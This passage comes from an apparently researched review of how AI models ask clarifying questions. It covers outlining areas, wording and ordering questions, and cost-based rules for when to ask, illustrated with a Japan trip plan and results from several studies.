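Merging has to come before ranking, or two versions of one area could take up two places on the final list. ExploreLLM stops after the first step, which is why one participant wanted to delete cards. OntoAgent merges while building its outline, then drops and ranks during the interview. In the table, scoring the outline against the request raised coverage from 41% to 58%, and re-ranking before each question raised it again, which suggests that ranking matters a good deal. But Jin and colleagues added the parts in a fixed order, so the size of each gain may depend on which parts were already in place.

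Neither CARE nor OntoAgent has a final step that narrows the list of areas. CARE keeps asking questions until it judges that it has enough information, and OntoAgent continues until it runs out of slots to fill or reaches a limit, which was 20 turns in the tests. Twenty questions may be reasonable before building a website, but few people would put up with that many for a holiday itinerary.

### The argument for dividing the request first

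One reason to use this procedure is that an assistant that asks the first useful question it thinks of will tend to ask about the obvious. The ReqElicitGym experiments by Jin and colleagues support this. Seven language models interviewed the simulated user without an outline, and even the best recovered only 32% of the missing details. The models did moderately well on what a website should contain and how people would use it, but recovered almost nothing about its style. Their useful questions often came late. Telling the models to reason before each question made the interviews shorter and more efficient, but didn't reliably increase how many details they recovered.

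Asking more questions doesn't seem to fix the clustering. In the OntoAgent tests, the short LLMREI prompt recovered 59% of the missing details about interaction and 51% of those about content, but only 9% of those about style. All this evidence comes from websites, and from a test that counts style the same as everything else. A human interviewer might also leave the colours until later. Still, the omission persists across so many models and prompts that it is unlikely to be chance.

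The second premise is that a list of areas widens coverage. If "style" is on the list, the assistant will reach it even when nothing in the conversation suggests it. OntoAgent's results fit this, with the reservations above. There is also some support from real users. In Peng and colleagues' study, 17 of the 22 participants said CARE's questions made them think of things they would otherwise have missed. One was planning to take up baseball and had never considered what style of coach he wanted. But wider coverage improves the result only if the extra areas matter, and the participants didn't rate CARE's answers as significantly more comprehensive than the chatbot's.

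The last premise is that users can see a list of areas and correct it. They can delete "nightlife", add "my father uses a wheelchair", and go straight to what matters to them. Direct questions reveal the areas one at a time, and users can't tell what the assistant will never ask. Ten of CARE's participants valued the panel that displayed their needs, and Ma and colleagues found that people liked being able to refer back to the cards. Neither study measured whether users' corrections improved the result. The premise also fails for systems that don't show users the list, such as OntoAgent. Even when users can see the list, deleting an irrelevant area is easier than adding a missing one, particularly if their intent is unformed and they don't know the area exists.

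If all three premises hold, dividing the request into areas first should help the questions cover more of what matters. The first premise has the best support. The second depends on the quality of the list, and the third depends on an interface that lets people edit it.

### Imposed frames, checklists and missing links

A list also shapes what the user thinks about. Someone who asks for help with a trip to Tokyo because they are exhausted may see eight cards about what to research and book, and none about rest. They may then choose among museums without questioning whether they want a busy trip. Peng and colleagues argue that when an assistant answers immediately, users can become attached to the first solution and lose interest in alternatives. A first list of areas could have the same effect.

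Direct questions can also impose a frame. Korn and colleagues found that their short prompt often led the model to suggest new ideas, such as a loyalty programme for the salon's customers, and that these suggestions sometimes steered the conversation. They thought more general questions might influence people less. An assistant can reduce this effect by inviting users to raise areas it hasn't listed. OntoAgent asks whether anything else remains, but only within an aspect that the outline already contains.

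A stored list can also lead a system to ask everyone the same questions. Korn and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on this. They compared their three-sentence prompt with a long one that contained a five-step interview guide, set sequences of follow-up questions and example scenarios. GPT-4o conducted 33 interviews, each with one of the two prompts. The interviewees, mostly computer science students, played a client who wanted software for a hair salon or a ski resort. Korn and colleagues then checked which of the requirements in the client's brief GPT-4o had elicited.

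The short prompt did better. It drew out 61% of the requirements fully and another 13% in part, and every requirement came up in at least one interview. With the long prompt, two of the salon's eight requirements never came up. About 29% of the long prompt's questions were templates with a detail such as "customer portal" filled in, compared with 13% of the short prompt's. About 60% of the short prompt's questions built on what the client had said or added something new, compared with 43% of the long prompt's. However, reviewers noticed somewhat fewer interviewing mistakes with the long prompt, and the model was better at closing with a summary.

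The long prompt mainly told the model how to run an interview, so this result is more a warning about rigid instructions than a test of dividing a request into areas. The two groups also had different mixes of scenarios. Of the 17 interviews with the long prompt, 11 concerned the ski resort and six the salon, while seven of the 16 with the short prompt concerned the ski resort. In the later simulated tests, the two prompts recovered almost the same share of details, but the long prompt had a far worse timing score (0.09 against 0.49), so its useful questions came late. OntoAgent did better than both prompts despite having more structure, perhaps because it keeps reordering its outline to fit the conversation, so a fixed order may do more harm than the list itself.

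A flat list also ignores the links between areas. An assistant that asks about destination and activities together may suggest activities that the destination doesn't offer. Liao and colleagues designed Prism to address this problem. For each stored request, a language model proposed which areas had to be settled before others, and people checked its proposals by looking for counterexamples, such as a case where someone could choose activities without knowing the destination. Prism then sorts the areas into layers. It asks about everything in the first layer at once, in a table with suggested answers, and uses the replies to write the questions for the next layer.

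Liao and colleagues report that this cut logical conflicts between questions to 11.5%. Users rated their interactions with Prism 14.4% higher than those with Mistral-Interact, an earlier model that asks its questions in sequence, and the average task was 34.8% shorter. Prism had its own training and a different interface, so these figures reflect the whole system, not the links alone. Prism's links run in one direction, from a prerequisite to whatever depends on it. That works for destination and activities, but not for budget and length of stay, where either may have to change to fit the other.

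### How close the experiments come to a clean test

No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of dividing a request into areas before asking questions. OntoAgent's outline comes with ready-made questions and its own procedure for choosing among them, and the comparisons for ExploreLLM, CARE and Prism change several things at once. A clean test would give the same model the same requests, interface and number of questions in two conditions. The model would list areas before asking in one condition, and reason with no limit on length but without making a list in the other.

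The nearest equivalent concerns types of ambiguity instead of areas. *Clarifying Ambiguities* (Tang, Soulier and Guigue, 2025) gave a small language model, Llama-3-8B, four prompts for writing clarifying questions about search queries. One only asked for a question. Another also defined three types of ambiguity: the words have several meanings, the query is too broad, or it is narrower than what the user wants. A third told the model to reason freely before asking. The last defined the types and told the model to decide which ones applied before writing a question to match.

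Tang and colleagues scored the questions by their similarity in meaning to questions that people had written. On ClariQ, a set of 298 queries, the direct prompt scored 79.3 out of 100, the prompt with definitions 78.8, free reasoning 80.0, and deciding on the type first 82.0. The order was the same on two other sets of queries. Giving the model a list of types helped only when the model had to use it, and the benefit wasn't just from extra thinking, because deciding on the type first also scored higher than free reasoning. The gap between those two methods was widest for the most ambiguous queries, where deciding on the type scored 82.4 and free reasoning 78.0.

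If the same is true of areas, an assistant should work out which areas apply to each request, and pasting a standard list into its instructions would do little good. But a type of ambiguity is much less specific than an area. Knowing that "plan a trip to Japan" is too broad doesn't tell the assistant whether to ask about budget or purpose. Similarity to a human's question is also an indirect measure of whether a question helps.

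Tang and colleagues therefore also had a simulated user answer the questions, and measured how well a search engine then ranked the relevant pages. On one set of web queries, the ranking score was 0.123 without clarification, 0.232 after one direct question, 0.238 after a question written with free reasoning, and 0.244 after a question based on the type of ambiguity. Most of the improvement came from asking any question, and the difference between the last two scores was not statistically significant. A list can't help much when the assistant can ask about only one thing. Dividing the request probably matters more in longer exchanges, such as the website interviews, where an assistant can ask many questions and still miss a whole category of what the user wants.

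## Turning an area into a question the user can answer

Once an assistant picks an area to ask about, it can word the question in several ways. The table shows four forms for each of two areas of the Japan trip, the traveller's interests and budget. A stated assumption isn't strictly a question, but the user can respond to it like one.

| Form | Interests | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | What do you most want to see or do in Japan? | How much do you want to spend per person, not counting flights? |
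| Question with options | Which matters most to you: food, history, nature, city life or something else? | Per person, without flights, is your budget under £1,500, £1,500 to £3,000, or over £3,000? |
| Yes-or-no confirmation | Is food the main reason for the trip? | Is £2,000 per person, without flights, about right? |
| Stated assumption | I've assumed you're mainly interested in food and history. | I've assumed about £2,000 per person, without flights. |

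### What each form gains and loses

An open question lets the traveller give an answer that no list would include, such as wanting to see the town their grandmother came from, but it takes more effort to answer. *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates*, from the US polling organisation Pew Research Center, points out that picking from a list is much quicker than composing an answer and typing it on a phone. In Pew's online surveys, people skip 1% to 2% of closed questions on average, but the rate can reach 10% or more for open ones.

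In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li, Tamkin and colleagues had GPT-4 question people for five minutes about their tastes and values. It asked open questions or yes-or-no questions, or showed people examples to judge. The answers were often more informative to the model than a paragraph people had written about their own preferences. Li and colleagues expected open questions to bring out the broadest information, but warned that they could be too broad or too hard to answer. One of their sample questions is about what hobbies a person enjoys and why those hobbies captivate them, which is a lot to ask of someone who only wants articles to read. A traveller who doesn't yet know what they want may find it easier to judge an example, such as a sample day in Kyoto.

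Listing options makes a question quicker to answer and can reveal possibilities, but it also steers the answer. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll that asked Americans which issue had mattered most to their vote in 2008. When the economy was one of five listed options, 58% chose it, but only 35% of those who answered in their own words named it. Just 8% of the people who saw the options gave an answer that wasn't listed, though they were free to, compared with 43% of those who answered the open question. Adding "something else" to a list of interests is therefore worthwhile, but it won't remove much of the steering.

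Paludan, Fredsgård and colleagues (2025), in *If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours*, had 50 people prepare for an imaginary meeting with a designer by answering 17 questions. Some wrote all their answers. Others could choose from lists, pictures and colours, or write an answer if nothing fitted. The choices produced clearer answers, but participants rated the versions with choices about half a point lower, on a scale from −3 to 3, for dependability, which reflects how much people feel in control. The gain in clarity is less impressive than it sounds because the researcher who graded the answers gave top marks for complete, grammatical sentences, and people who pick a ready-made answer don't have to write one.

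The value of an answer also depends on what the assistant can do with it. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) compared open questions with choices between two items, and found that open questions worked far better when a language model used the answers to predict people's preferences. A separate statistical model made even better predictions, but it couldn't use open answers. Today's assistants can read free text, so they have less reason than a survey or web form to limit users to fixed options.

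A yes-or-no confirmation is the easiest to answer, but the assistant learns little from a "no" and can be misled by a "yes". Pew Research Center warns that some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey, especially if they know little about the subject, and recommends offering a choice between alternatives instead. For example, a first-time visitor who doesn't know what a trip to Japan costs may well agree that £2,000 sounds about right. Confirmations are safer for facts the assistant already has evidence for, such as dates from a flight booking.

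A stated assumption takes the least effort from the user because it doesn't need a reply. But if the traveller says nothing about the £2,000, the assistant can't tell whether they agree or never read that line.

### Options that fit together and fit the question

The number of possible answers helps determine the form of the question. *A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) used a rule based on this number to write example questions for training a model. Questions with two or three options describe each one briefly, those with four to eight just list them, and those with more are left open. The paper didn't test this rule against any other. Pew Research Center usually stops at four or five options because people struggle to keep more in mind, especially when someone reads the list aloud. It uses longer lists for facts such as religion, where people only have to find their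 own.

Language models often leave out valid options. He and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on questions with several readings. When it recognised the ambiguity, 93% of the options it offered were correct, but it included only 73% of those in the reference answers. When it was given retrieved documents, it included 64%. Those readings could be listed in full because they came from a conversation or a set of documents. A traveller's possible interests can't be, which is another reason to let the user give an answer that isn't listed.

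Options also need to belong to the same area. *Analyzing Coherency in Facet-based Clarification Prompt Generation for Search* uses the example of a search for "gift ideas". "Men" and "women" fit together because both say who the gift is for, and "birthday gifts" and "wedding gifts" fit together because both give the occasion. "Women" and "birthday gifts" do not fit together, because someone shopping for a woman's birthday could pick either, and their answer would leave out either the occasion or the recipient. A set can also fail because one option uses "gift" to mean a talent, or because only some of the options repeat the words of the search.

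The 2024 study used a program trained to recognise sets of options that fitted together. It classified 78% of the sets in a large collection from Bing as incoherent. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average coherence score fell from 0.39 for sets of two options to 0.07 for sets of five. These figures probably understate coherence, because the training labels counted any set that repeated the original search as incoherent, and the program was right only 82% of the time on Bing's sets. No users took part, so the study can't show how much incoherent options bother people. One set may also be more useful than another without being more coherent. Crowdworkers thought Bing's sets would help a search more than sets written by a language model, but their coherence ratings did not differ significantly.

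For the Japan trip, the options "food, history or a relaxed pace" mix interests with pace. "Food, history or nature" keeps to one area, but a traveller may want all three, so the assistant has to ask which matters most or allow several answers. Budget bands must not overlap, or a traveller with exactly £1,500 could fit two. Each option must also answer the question, so "Kyoto" can't be an option for "When are you going?"

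*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends putting the most likely option first, and sometimes preselecting it, to save people time. This can steer people more strongly toward that option, since people who fill in a survey themselves tend to choose answers near the top. Pew Research Center often shuffles its answer options for that reason, but keeps scales in order. An assistant could likewise shuffle a list of interests but keep budget ranges in order.

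### Why questions fail

A question fails if the user can't know the answer. A first-time visitor can't answer "How many nights should you spend in Kyoto?" The assistant would do better to ask how much they enjoy temples and gardens, and work out the number of nights itself. For software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that answerable questions tend to be specific, narrow, grounded in evidence and easy to act on.

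Another common fault is asking about several things in one question. If an assistant asks "Who are you going with, and what's your budget?", the traveller may answer only one part. "Do you want a cheap, relaxed trip?" is worse, because "no" could mean they want to spend more or see more. *Is That Clear?* (2026) avoided this in an experiment with AI recommendations by using a separate question with two options for each decision.

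A question that only repeats the request, such as "What kind of trip to Japan would you like me to plan?", gives the traveller nothing new to respond to. The instructions for a test agent in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) forbid such rephrasing. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) tells models not to ask for the final answer, and not to list every possible meaning before asking. For the request "Where is the City-County Building?", its example of a good question is which city the user means.

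Jargon can make a sensible question hard to answer. "Do you want Green Car seats?" will puzzle most people who haven't travelled by train in Japan, but they can say whether they would pay extra for first class.

In *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025) compiled a longer list of mistakes from research on interviews about software requirements. They hired four trained interviewers, all students with at least two years of industry experience, to ask people how they find flats, restaurants, hiking trails and clinics. GPT-4o then checked 30 of the interviewers' questions for 14 mistakes. It also wrote a question at each of those 30 points in the interviews, with instructions to avoid all 14 mistakes, and checked its own questions too.

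| Mistake | Interviewers' questions (of 30) | GPT-4o's questions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the interviewee's assumptions unexamined | 25 | 7 |
| Doesn't look for alternatives | 28 | 22 |
| Accepts an unclear statement | 16 | 9 |
| Accepts a contradictory statement | 2 | 5 |
| Doesn't draw out unspoken knowledge | 20 | 3 |
| Is too generic | 10 | 1 |
| Is too long or complicated | 7 | 3 |
| Uses jargon | 1 | 0 |
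| Needs technical knowledge to answer | 1 | 0 |
| Doesn't suit this interviewee | 0 | 0 |
| Asks the interviewee for a solution | 2 | 0 |
| Mixes several requirements | 12 | 12 |
| Has more than one possible meaning | 27 | 2 |
| Is too vague to mean anything | 12 | 2 |

Only one of GPT-4o's 30 questions avoided every mistake, though 28 avoided at least 11. Avoiding every mistake is a very strict standard, since a short question can hardly resolve a contradiction and explore alternatives at the same time. The bundling result is more worrying, because telling GPT-4o not to mix requirements seems to have made no difference. GPT-4o may also be a poor judge of jargon, since it found jargon in one of the interviewers' questions while a human analyst found it in seven.

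Shen and colleagues also had people rate questions from GPT-4o and human interviewers. When GPT-4o saw only the preceding conversation, with no list of mistakes, its questions were rated about the same as the interviewers' for relevance, clarity and informativeness. In a second comparison, GPT-4o and the analyst each rewrote faulty questions to avoid one named mistake. Raters thought GPT-4o avoided the mistake better in 87 of 128 pairs (68%). They also rated its questions higher for relevance (4.4 against 3.5 out of 5), clarity (4.5 against 3.9) and informativeness (4.1 against 3.6).

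One analyst wrote all the human questions in that second comparison. No interviewee answered the rewritten ones, so the ratings measure only how good the questions looked. In the website interviews by Jin and colleagues, though, a prompt based on such mistakes drew out far more missing details than plain GPT-5.1.

In *Curiosity by Design*, Darji and Lutellier (2025) trained a small model to ask clarifying questions about vague programming requests, then had undergraduates compare its questions with those from the same model without this training. Across 100 comparisons, the undergraduates preferred the trained model's questions 68% of the time for precision and focus, meaning how exactly a question targeted the missing detail. They preferred them 53% of the time for how easily the question would help someone rewrite the request, and 45% of the time for how well it fitted the programming task,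 where many comparisons were ties. The untrained model was a weak baseline, and another language model had written the requests.

One example combines two forms of question. Given an unfinished function for fetching user data, the trained model asked what data the function should return, giving a name and an email address as examples, and what should happen if the request failed. The simulated user answered only the question about data.

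The quality of an assistant's questions may matter more than their number. *Claw-Eval* (2026) tested 13 models in consultations where a simulated user gradually revealed what it needed. A score for how targeted the questions were and how logically they followed one another accounted for 76% of the variation in the models' success rates, while the number of rounds accounted for less than 1%. This is only a correlation, and stronger models may both ask better questions and make better use of the answers.

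### Which question to ask first

Broad questions should usually come before narrow ones. The assistant needs to find out whether "plan" means an itinerary or bookings before it asks about cancellation terms. Questions whose answers could make others unnecessary should usually come early too. For example, a traveller who says they mainly want to visit their sister in Osaka may not need a hotel. *CONTRA* (2026), a method for coding assistants, chooses each question based on the answers so far and tries not to ask for anything the user has already provided.

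*Consequence-guided clarification* turns a similar idea into a calculation, for software that designs stiff structures from incomplete specifications. The 2026 method asks about mandatory details first. For everything else, it considers the set S of versions of the request that are still possible, and the designs d it could deliver. L(d, t) is the loss from delivering design d when the user wanted version t. The smallest worst-case loss it can guarantee is:

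B(S) = min over d of [max over t in S of L(d, t)]

It scores each question q by assuming that the user will give the least helpful answer v:

score(q) = max over v of B(versions in S consistent with answer v)

The assistant next asks the question with the lowest score, which is the penalty for the worst mistake it could still make after the user answers. Suppose a traveller might want hiking or museums, and a hotel or a ryokan. Planning the wrong activity has a penalty of 10 points, and booking the wrong accommodation has a penalty of 2. Asking about the activity leaves a worst penalty of 2, while asking about accommodation leaves one of 10, so the assistant asks about the activity first. With this rule, the assistant looks only one question ahead, so the full sequence may not be the best possible. The rule also gives unlikely answers as much weight as likely ones.

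Earlier questions can affect later answers. Pew Research Center usually puts open questions about national problems near the start of a survey, because people who have just answered related closed questions are much more likely to mention the topics those questions raised. To learn a traveller's own interests, an assistant should therefore ask about them before listing any. But if the traveller can't answer, options may be more useful than another open question.

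### One question at a time, a form, or controls in the result

Asking one question per turn lets the assistant adapt each question to the last answer. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a test based on scientific computing tasks, requires this and allows 11 turns because each request can contain up to ten planted problems. In the instructions for its question tool, LangChain, which makes software for building AI agents, instead tells the agent to group related questions, and to use multiple choice when there are clear options and a text box otherwise.

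A form shows users all the questions at once and lets them change earlier answers. One participant in Paludan and colleagues' study wanted a "back" button in the chat version so they could change theirs. But a fixed form may ask about hotels even after the traveller has said they are staying with family. Prism, which asks its questions in layers, is a compromise. The choice between a form and a chat also depends on how much effort each extra turn takes.

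Questions are easy to miss in the middle of a long answer. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested several versions of a health assistant with people who had real health questions. Nearly everyone replied to at least one of the assistant's questions when it gave short answers or only asked questions. With a later version that gave longer answers and put its questions in varying places, only one person in ten answered directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical. The researchers then moved the questions to the end of the answer, and also tried putting the questions and the answer in separate columns. Six people preferred two columns and four preferred one, so the best layout isn't clear.

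An assistant can also produce a result and put its questions next to the parts they affect. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (Kim, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes Ditto, a system that turns a request into an interactive page, such as a planner. Ditto adds "marks" that invite the user to change something. For example, a light tint shows that Ditto has guessed a weekly budget, and the user can edit the figure directly. Other marks offer alternative layouts or leave a space to fill. Ditto can also ask questions or show a rough sketch before it builds the page.

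The designs vary in six respects: how finished the page looks, how noticeable the marks are, how many appear at once, how often they return, how strongly they prompt the user to answer, and how closely they attach to a particular part of the page. Kim and colleagues chose these partly because of an earlier study in which ten people looked at finished pages. When prompted, they made 332 requests for changes, but they often said a polished page didn't look like something they could change.

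Twelve people then used Ditto for three tasks each. They responded to 139 of the 330 marks they saw (42%). They rated 169 preferences and said that 63% of these came from seeing the mark and were not already on their minds. This suggests that the marks helped people form preferences, but for 79% of the preferences expressed through marks, people chose from the listed alternatives. The poll about the economy shows how strongly options can steer people's answers, so some of these preferences may have come from the list.

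Participants responded to 50% of the marks that interrupted them and 37% of the quieter ones. They responded to 24% of marks shown for the first time, but only 13% to 15% of marks shown again after being skipped. They preferred marks that proposed alternatives over marks that only signalled uncertainty. One participant wanted "better questions, not more questions". Timing mattered too, and another participant asked why an important question had appeared only after the relevant decision.

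Participants rated the marks they had ignored almost as highly as those they had used (3.97 and 3.98 out of 5), partly because seeing the alternatives confirmed that they liked the page as it was. An assistant that counts only clicks would miss that users can value marks they ignore.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that reactions depended more on the person than on the task. The person accounted for 48% of the variation in how often participants responded, and the task for 3%. This evidence is weak because, with 12 people and three tasks in 36 sessions, chance alone would give about 31% and 6%, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The study also didn't compare Ditto with a version without marks, so it can't show whether people ended up with better pages.

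## When to ask and when to attempt an answer

Even a well-worded question takes time to read and answer, and the user may not need it if the assistant can guess correctly. Whether a question is worth asking depends on how likely the guess is to be right, how much trouble a wrong guess would cause the user, and how long the user would take to answer.

### A rule for a single question

An assistant should ask about an area if

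(1 − p) × L > c

where p is the chance that its best guess is right, L is the number of minutes the user loses if the guess is wrong, and c is the number of minutes the user needs to read and answer the question. If the assistant guesses, the user loses (1 − p) × L minutes on average. If it asks, the user loses c minutes. The left side is the value of the question, and the question is worth asking if its value exceeds its cost.

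The table applies the rule to four areas of the Japan trip, with c set at one minute. The figures are only illustrative.

| Area | Chance the guess is right (p) | Minutes lost if wrong (L) | Value of asking | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interests | 0.4 | 20 | 12 | 11 |
| Budget | 0.6 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Diet | 0.9 | 5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Itinerary format | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 | −0.625 |

When planning a trip, the assistant should ask about the traveller's interests and budget. It can assume that the traveller eats everything and wants a day-by-day list, and state these assumptions in its answer. A wrong guess about interests ruins most of the itinerary, but the assistant can turn a list into a table in seconds.

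By the same rule, guessing is at least as good as asking once the assistant's confidence, p, reaches 1 − c/L. This threshold is 95% for interests, 90% for budget and 80% for diet. Asking about format is never worthwhile, however unsure the assistant is, because a wrong guess wastes less time than answering the question would take.

The rule simplifies in several ways. It assumes that the user knows the answer, but they may not have decided yet. If there is only a 50% chance that the traveller can say what interests them, the question is worth 6 minutes instead of 12, which is still easily enough to justify asking. The rule also treats all wrong guesses as equally bad, although planning for £1,500 hardly matters to someone with £1,600. It treats each area separately, although budget and length of stay depend on each other. Finally, it works only if p is realistic. An assistant that sets p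 at 95% for the traveller's interests will not ask about them, even if guesses like that are right only 40% of the time.

### Why the most informative question may not be the best

Some systems choose questions by information gain, which is the amount by which they expect the answer to reduce their uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, their entropy in bits is

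H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The information gain of a question is the entropy before asking minus the average entropy remaining after the answer. If the answer settles the area completely, the gain equals the original entropy.

By this measure, the question about format is the best of the four about Japan. Four equally likely formats have an entropy of 2 bits. Interests have about 1.92 bits if the best guess has a 40% chance and three alternatives have 20% each. A budget with two possible levels, at 60% and 40%, has about 0.97 bits, and a yes-or-no question about dietary restrictions has about 0.47. The format question ranks first even though it has the lowest value in the table, because information gain measures how unsure the assistant is, not how much the answer matters.

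The difference matters more if the diet question concerns a severe food allergy. Suppose there is still a 90% chance that the traveller has none, but a wrong guess now counts as a loss of 200 minutes, which is a very low estimate for a trip to hospital. The question still carries 0.47 bits, but its value rises from 0.5 to 20 minutes, making it the most valuable of the four. It would be worth asking even if the assistant were 99% sure that the traveller had no allergy.

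Information gain also doesn't determine when an assistant should stop asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* notes that systems using it often continue until they reach a fixed number of questions or a chosen level of confidence. With the value rule, the assistant stops when no remaining question is expected to help enough to justify asking it.

### When to group questions

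Each extra turn also adds a fixed f minutes, because the user has to wait for the assistant and then return to the conversation. A turn is worthwhile when the combined value of its questions exceeds f plus the time needed to answer them all.

Suppose f is 4 minutes. Asking about interests gains 12 − 1 − 4 = 7 minutes. Asking about budget in a separate turn loses a minute (4 − 1 − 4 = −1). But asking about both in one turn gains 16 − 2 − 4 = 10 minutes, so the budget question is worth adding to a turn the assistant is already taking. The ordinary diet question still isn't worth adding, because its value is less than the minute it takes to answer.

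Asking one question at a time makes sense if the first answer may make the second question unnecessary. If the chance of that is r, and each question takes c minutes to answer, separate turns save time only when

r > f / (f + c)

With f at 4 and c at 1, r has to be above 80%. In a quick chat, f may be close to zero, and then even a small chance of skipping a question favours separate turns. For an agent on a long task, f could be hours because the user may have left the desk, so the agent should ask its important questions together before it starts.

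### Stated assumptions and several answers at once

An assistant that states its assumptions can reduce the cost of a wrong guess, because the user may spot the mistake before relying on the result. Let q be the chance that the user notices, and r the minutes a correction then takes. The average loss from guessing becomes

(1 − p) × (q × r + (1 − q) × L)

Suppose the traveller notices a wrong assumption 80% of the time and needs two minutes to correct it. The average time lost by guessing then falls from 12 minutes to 3.4 for interests and from 4 minutes to 1.4 for budget. Asking is still better for both, though only slightly for budget. If the traveller notices 95% of the time, the average loss for budget falls to 0.96 minutes, and guessing becomes slightly better than asking.

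Much of the disagreement over whether to ask first or attempt first is about how likely the user is to notice a wrong assumption in the answer. People planning a trip to Japan notice when an itinerary is for the wrong month, but they are less likely to notice that £2,000 is too little for the trip they have in mind, especially if they have never been there.

Answering several readings of a request at once, as Saparina and Lapata trained a model to do, makes the response more likely to cover what the user meant. Suppose a user asks "What is the meaning of Smart?", and there is a 60% chance that they mean the adjective, a 35% chance that they mean the brand and a 5% chance that they mean something else. If a wrong answer wastes three minutes and asking a clarifying question takes one, defining only the adjective wastes 1.2 minutes on average, which is slightly worse than asking. Giving both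 definitions loses only 0.4 minutes on average, made up of 0.15 minutes for the 5% chance that neither is right and perhaps 15 seconds for reading the extra definition.

Answering several readings of a request at once works badly for a full itinerary. A second itinerary might take the user five minutes to read, and two would still leave out most of the possible trips. An assistant also can't try every reading when it has to act, since it can describe two hotels but shouldn't book both.

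### Estimating the numbers

No assistant has exact values for p, L or c. It can use a language model to estimate them, or learn from experience which questions tend to help.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. It uses τ-Bench, a test in which an agent uses software tools to serve simulated retail and airline customers. The agent is paired with a clarifier, a small language model that checks the result of each tool call and decides whether to ask the customer something. For example, if a search for an order fails because a detail is missing, the clarifier can ask for it. This is a cautious form of attempting first, as the agent acts and the clarifier asks only if the result shows that information is missing.

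To score a question during training, Deng and colleagues used a written statement of the customer's true goal. They measured how probable the model found that statement before and after the customer's answer:

reward = (average log-probability of the goal after the answer) − (average log-probability before it)

The reward is positive if the exchange made the true goal look more likely, and zero if the clarifier asked nothing. An answer that made the model confident of the wrong goal would reduce the entropy described above, but would get a negative reward here. The simulated customer also had to withhold details unless the clarifier asked specific, relevant questions. Otherwise, the clarifier could earn high rewards by asking generic ones.

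Deng and colleagues trained the clarifier on retail tasks only, then tested it on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The table gives average results across the retail and airline tasks.

| Clarifier | Tasks completed | Clarifications per task | Total steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 0 | 24.2 |
| Untrained | 14.9% | 4.2 | 28.1 |
| Trained on another model's ratings of its questions | 13.2% | 2.9 | 29.6 |
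| Trained on the goal's final probability alone | 12.8% | 2.4 | 29.2 |
| Trained on information gain | 17.8% | 1.3 | 25.1 |

The untrained clarifier asked the most questions but did not help. Training on ratings of question quality raised the completion rate on retail tasks from 16.5% to 18.3%, but lowered it on airline tasks from 14.3% to 8.0%. Evidently, a question can be rated highly without helping the agent.

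Using information gain improved results only slightly, by about two retail tasks and one or two airline tasks, averaged over three runs. It is also unclear why the version that didn't subtract the goal's starting probability did much worse. The training method ranks candidate questions for the same situation against one another, and they all share that starting probability, so subtracting it should make little difference to the ranking. The two versions may have treated the option of not asking differently, or some of the gap may be noise. More reassuringly, in tests with five different agents, the trained clarifier raised the success rate by 3.7% on average and added only 0.3 steps per task.

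*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents* describes a method called REVOIR that comes closer to the value rule and needs no training. At each turn, it works as follows:

1. A language model writes several guesses about what the user wants, five in the main test, and scores how well each fits the conversation. These scores do the work of p.
2. The model drafts a response and estimates how well it would satisfy each guess. A response that suits one guess and fails the others would be costly if wrong, so this step supplies L.
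3. The model drafts several questions. For each, it imagines how a user with a particular goal would answer, updates its scores, and estimates how good its response would then be.
4. It subtracts the cost of reading the question and writing the answer, which is c.
5. It asks the best question if the result is higher than the estimate for responding immediately. Otherwise, it responds.

The first test used ambiguous questions from a collection of 2,000, each with a list of possible meanings. A simulated user had one of these meanings in mind, and another language model graded the final answer from 0 to 1. When the assistant's first answer ended the conversation, REVOIR gave more correct answers than ordinary agents, which reasoned step by step, then chose whether to ask or answer, and rarely asked.

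Two other versions of REVOIR, one that used information gain and one that kept asking until it was sufficiently sure of the user's meaning, gave answers that were about as correct as the standard version's, perhaps slightly more so. But with GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, they asked between 1.3 and 2.8 times as many questions. In this test, using information gain mostly wasted the user's time and did little harm to the answers. The test favored information gain because each question had one hidden meaning, and learning it was nearly always useful. The test included nothing like the itinerary format, where there is a lot of uncertainty but little at stake.

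Users differ in how much they value being asked fewer questions, so the researchers subtracted a penalty from the correctness score for each question or correction. They tried a range of penalties with a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. REVOIR came first when the penalty exceeded 0.008 points out of 1 and second when there was no penalty, so its advantage comes from stopping at the right time.

In the second test, assistants cooked in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied about 50% of the preferences, almost the same as an assistant that always asked, but it asked one eleventh as many questions. When it also saw examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59%. A model trained specifically to ask questions in this kitchen satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The examples probably improved REVOIR's guesses,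 leaving fewer questions worth asking. That is encouraging for assistants that remember their users, though the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the examples from the benefit of choosing questions well.

REVOIR looks only one step ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful mainly because it leads to a better one. All its users were simulated. People checked a sample of the simulated user's decisions to accept or correct an answer and agreed with 72 of 89. They also agreed with 41 of 57 automatic grades.

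The experiments also suggest that thinking for longer may not be enough to make a model ask at the right times. Beyond a low level of reasoning effort, the ordinary agents asked very few questions, and their answers did not steadily improve. The researchers suggest that the models used the extra reasoning to compose an answer rather than to check whether they had understood the request. Training may also make models more likely to guess.

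### OpenAI's rules

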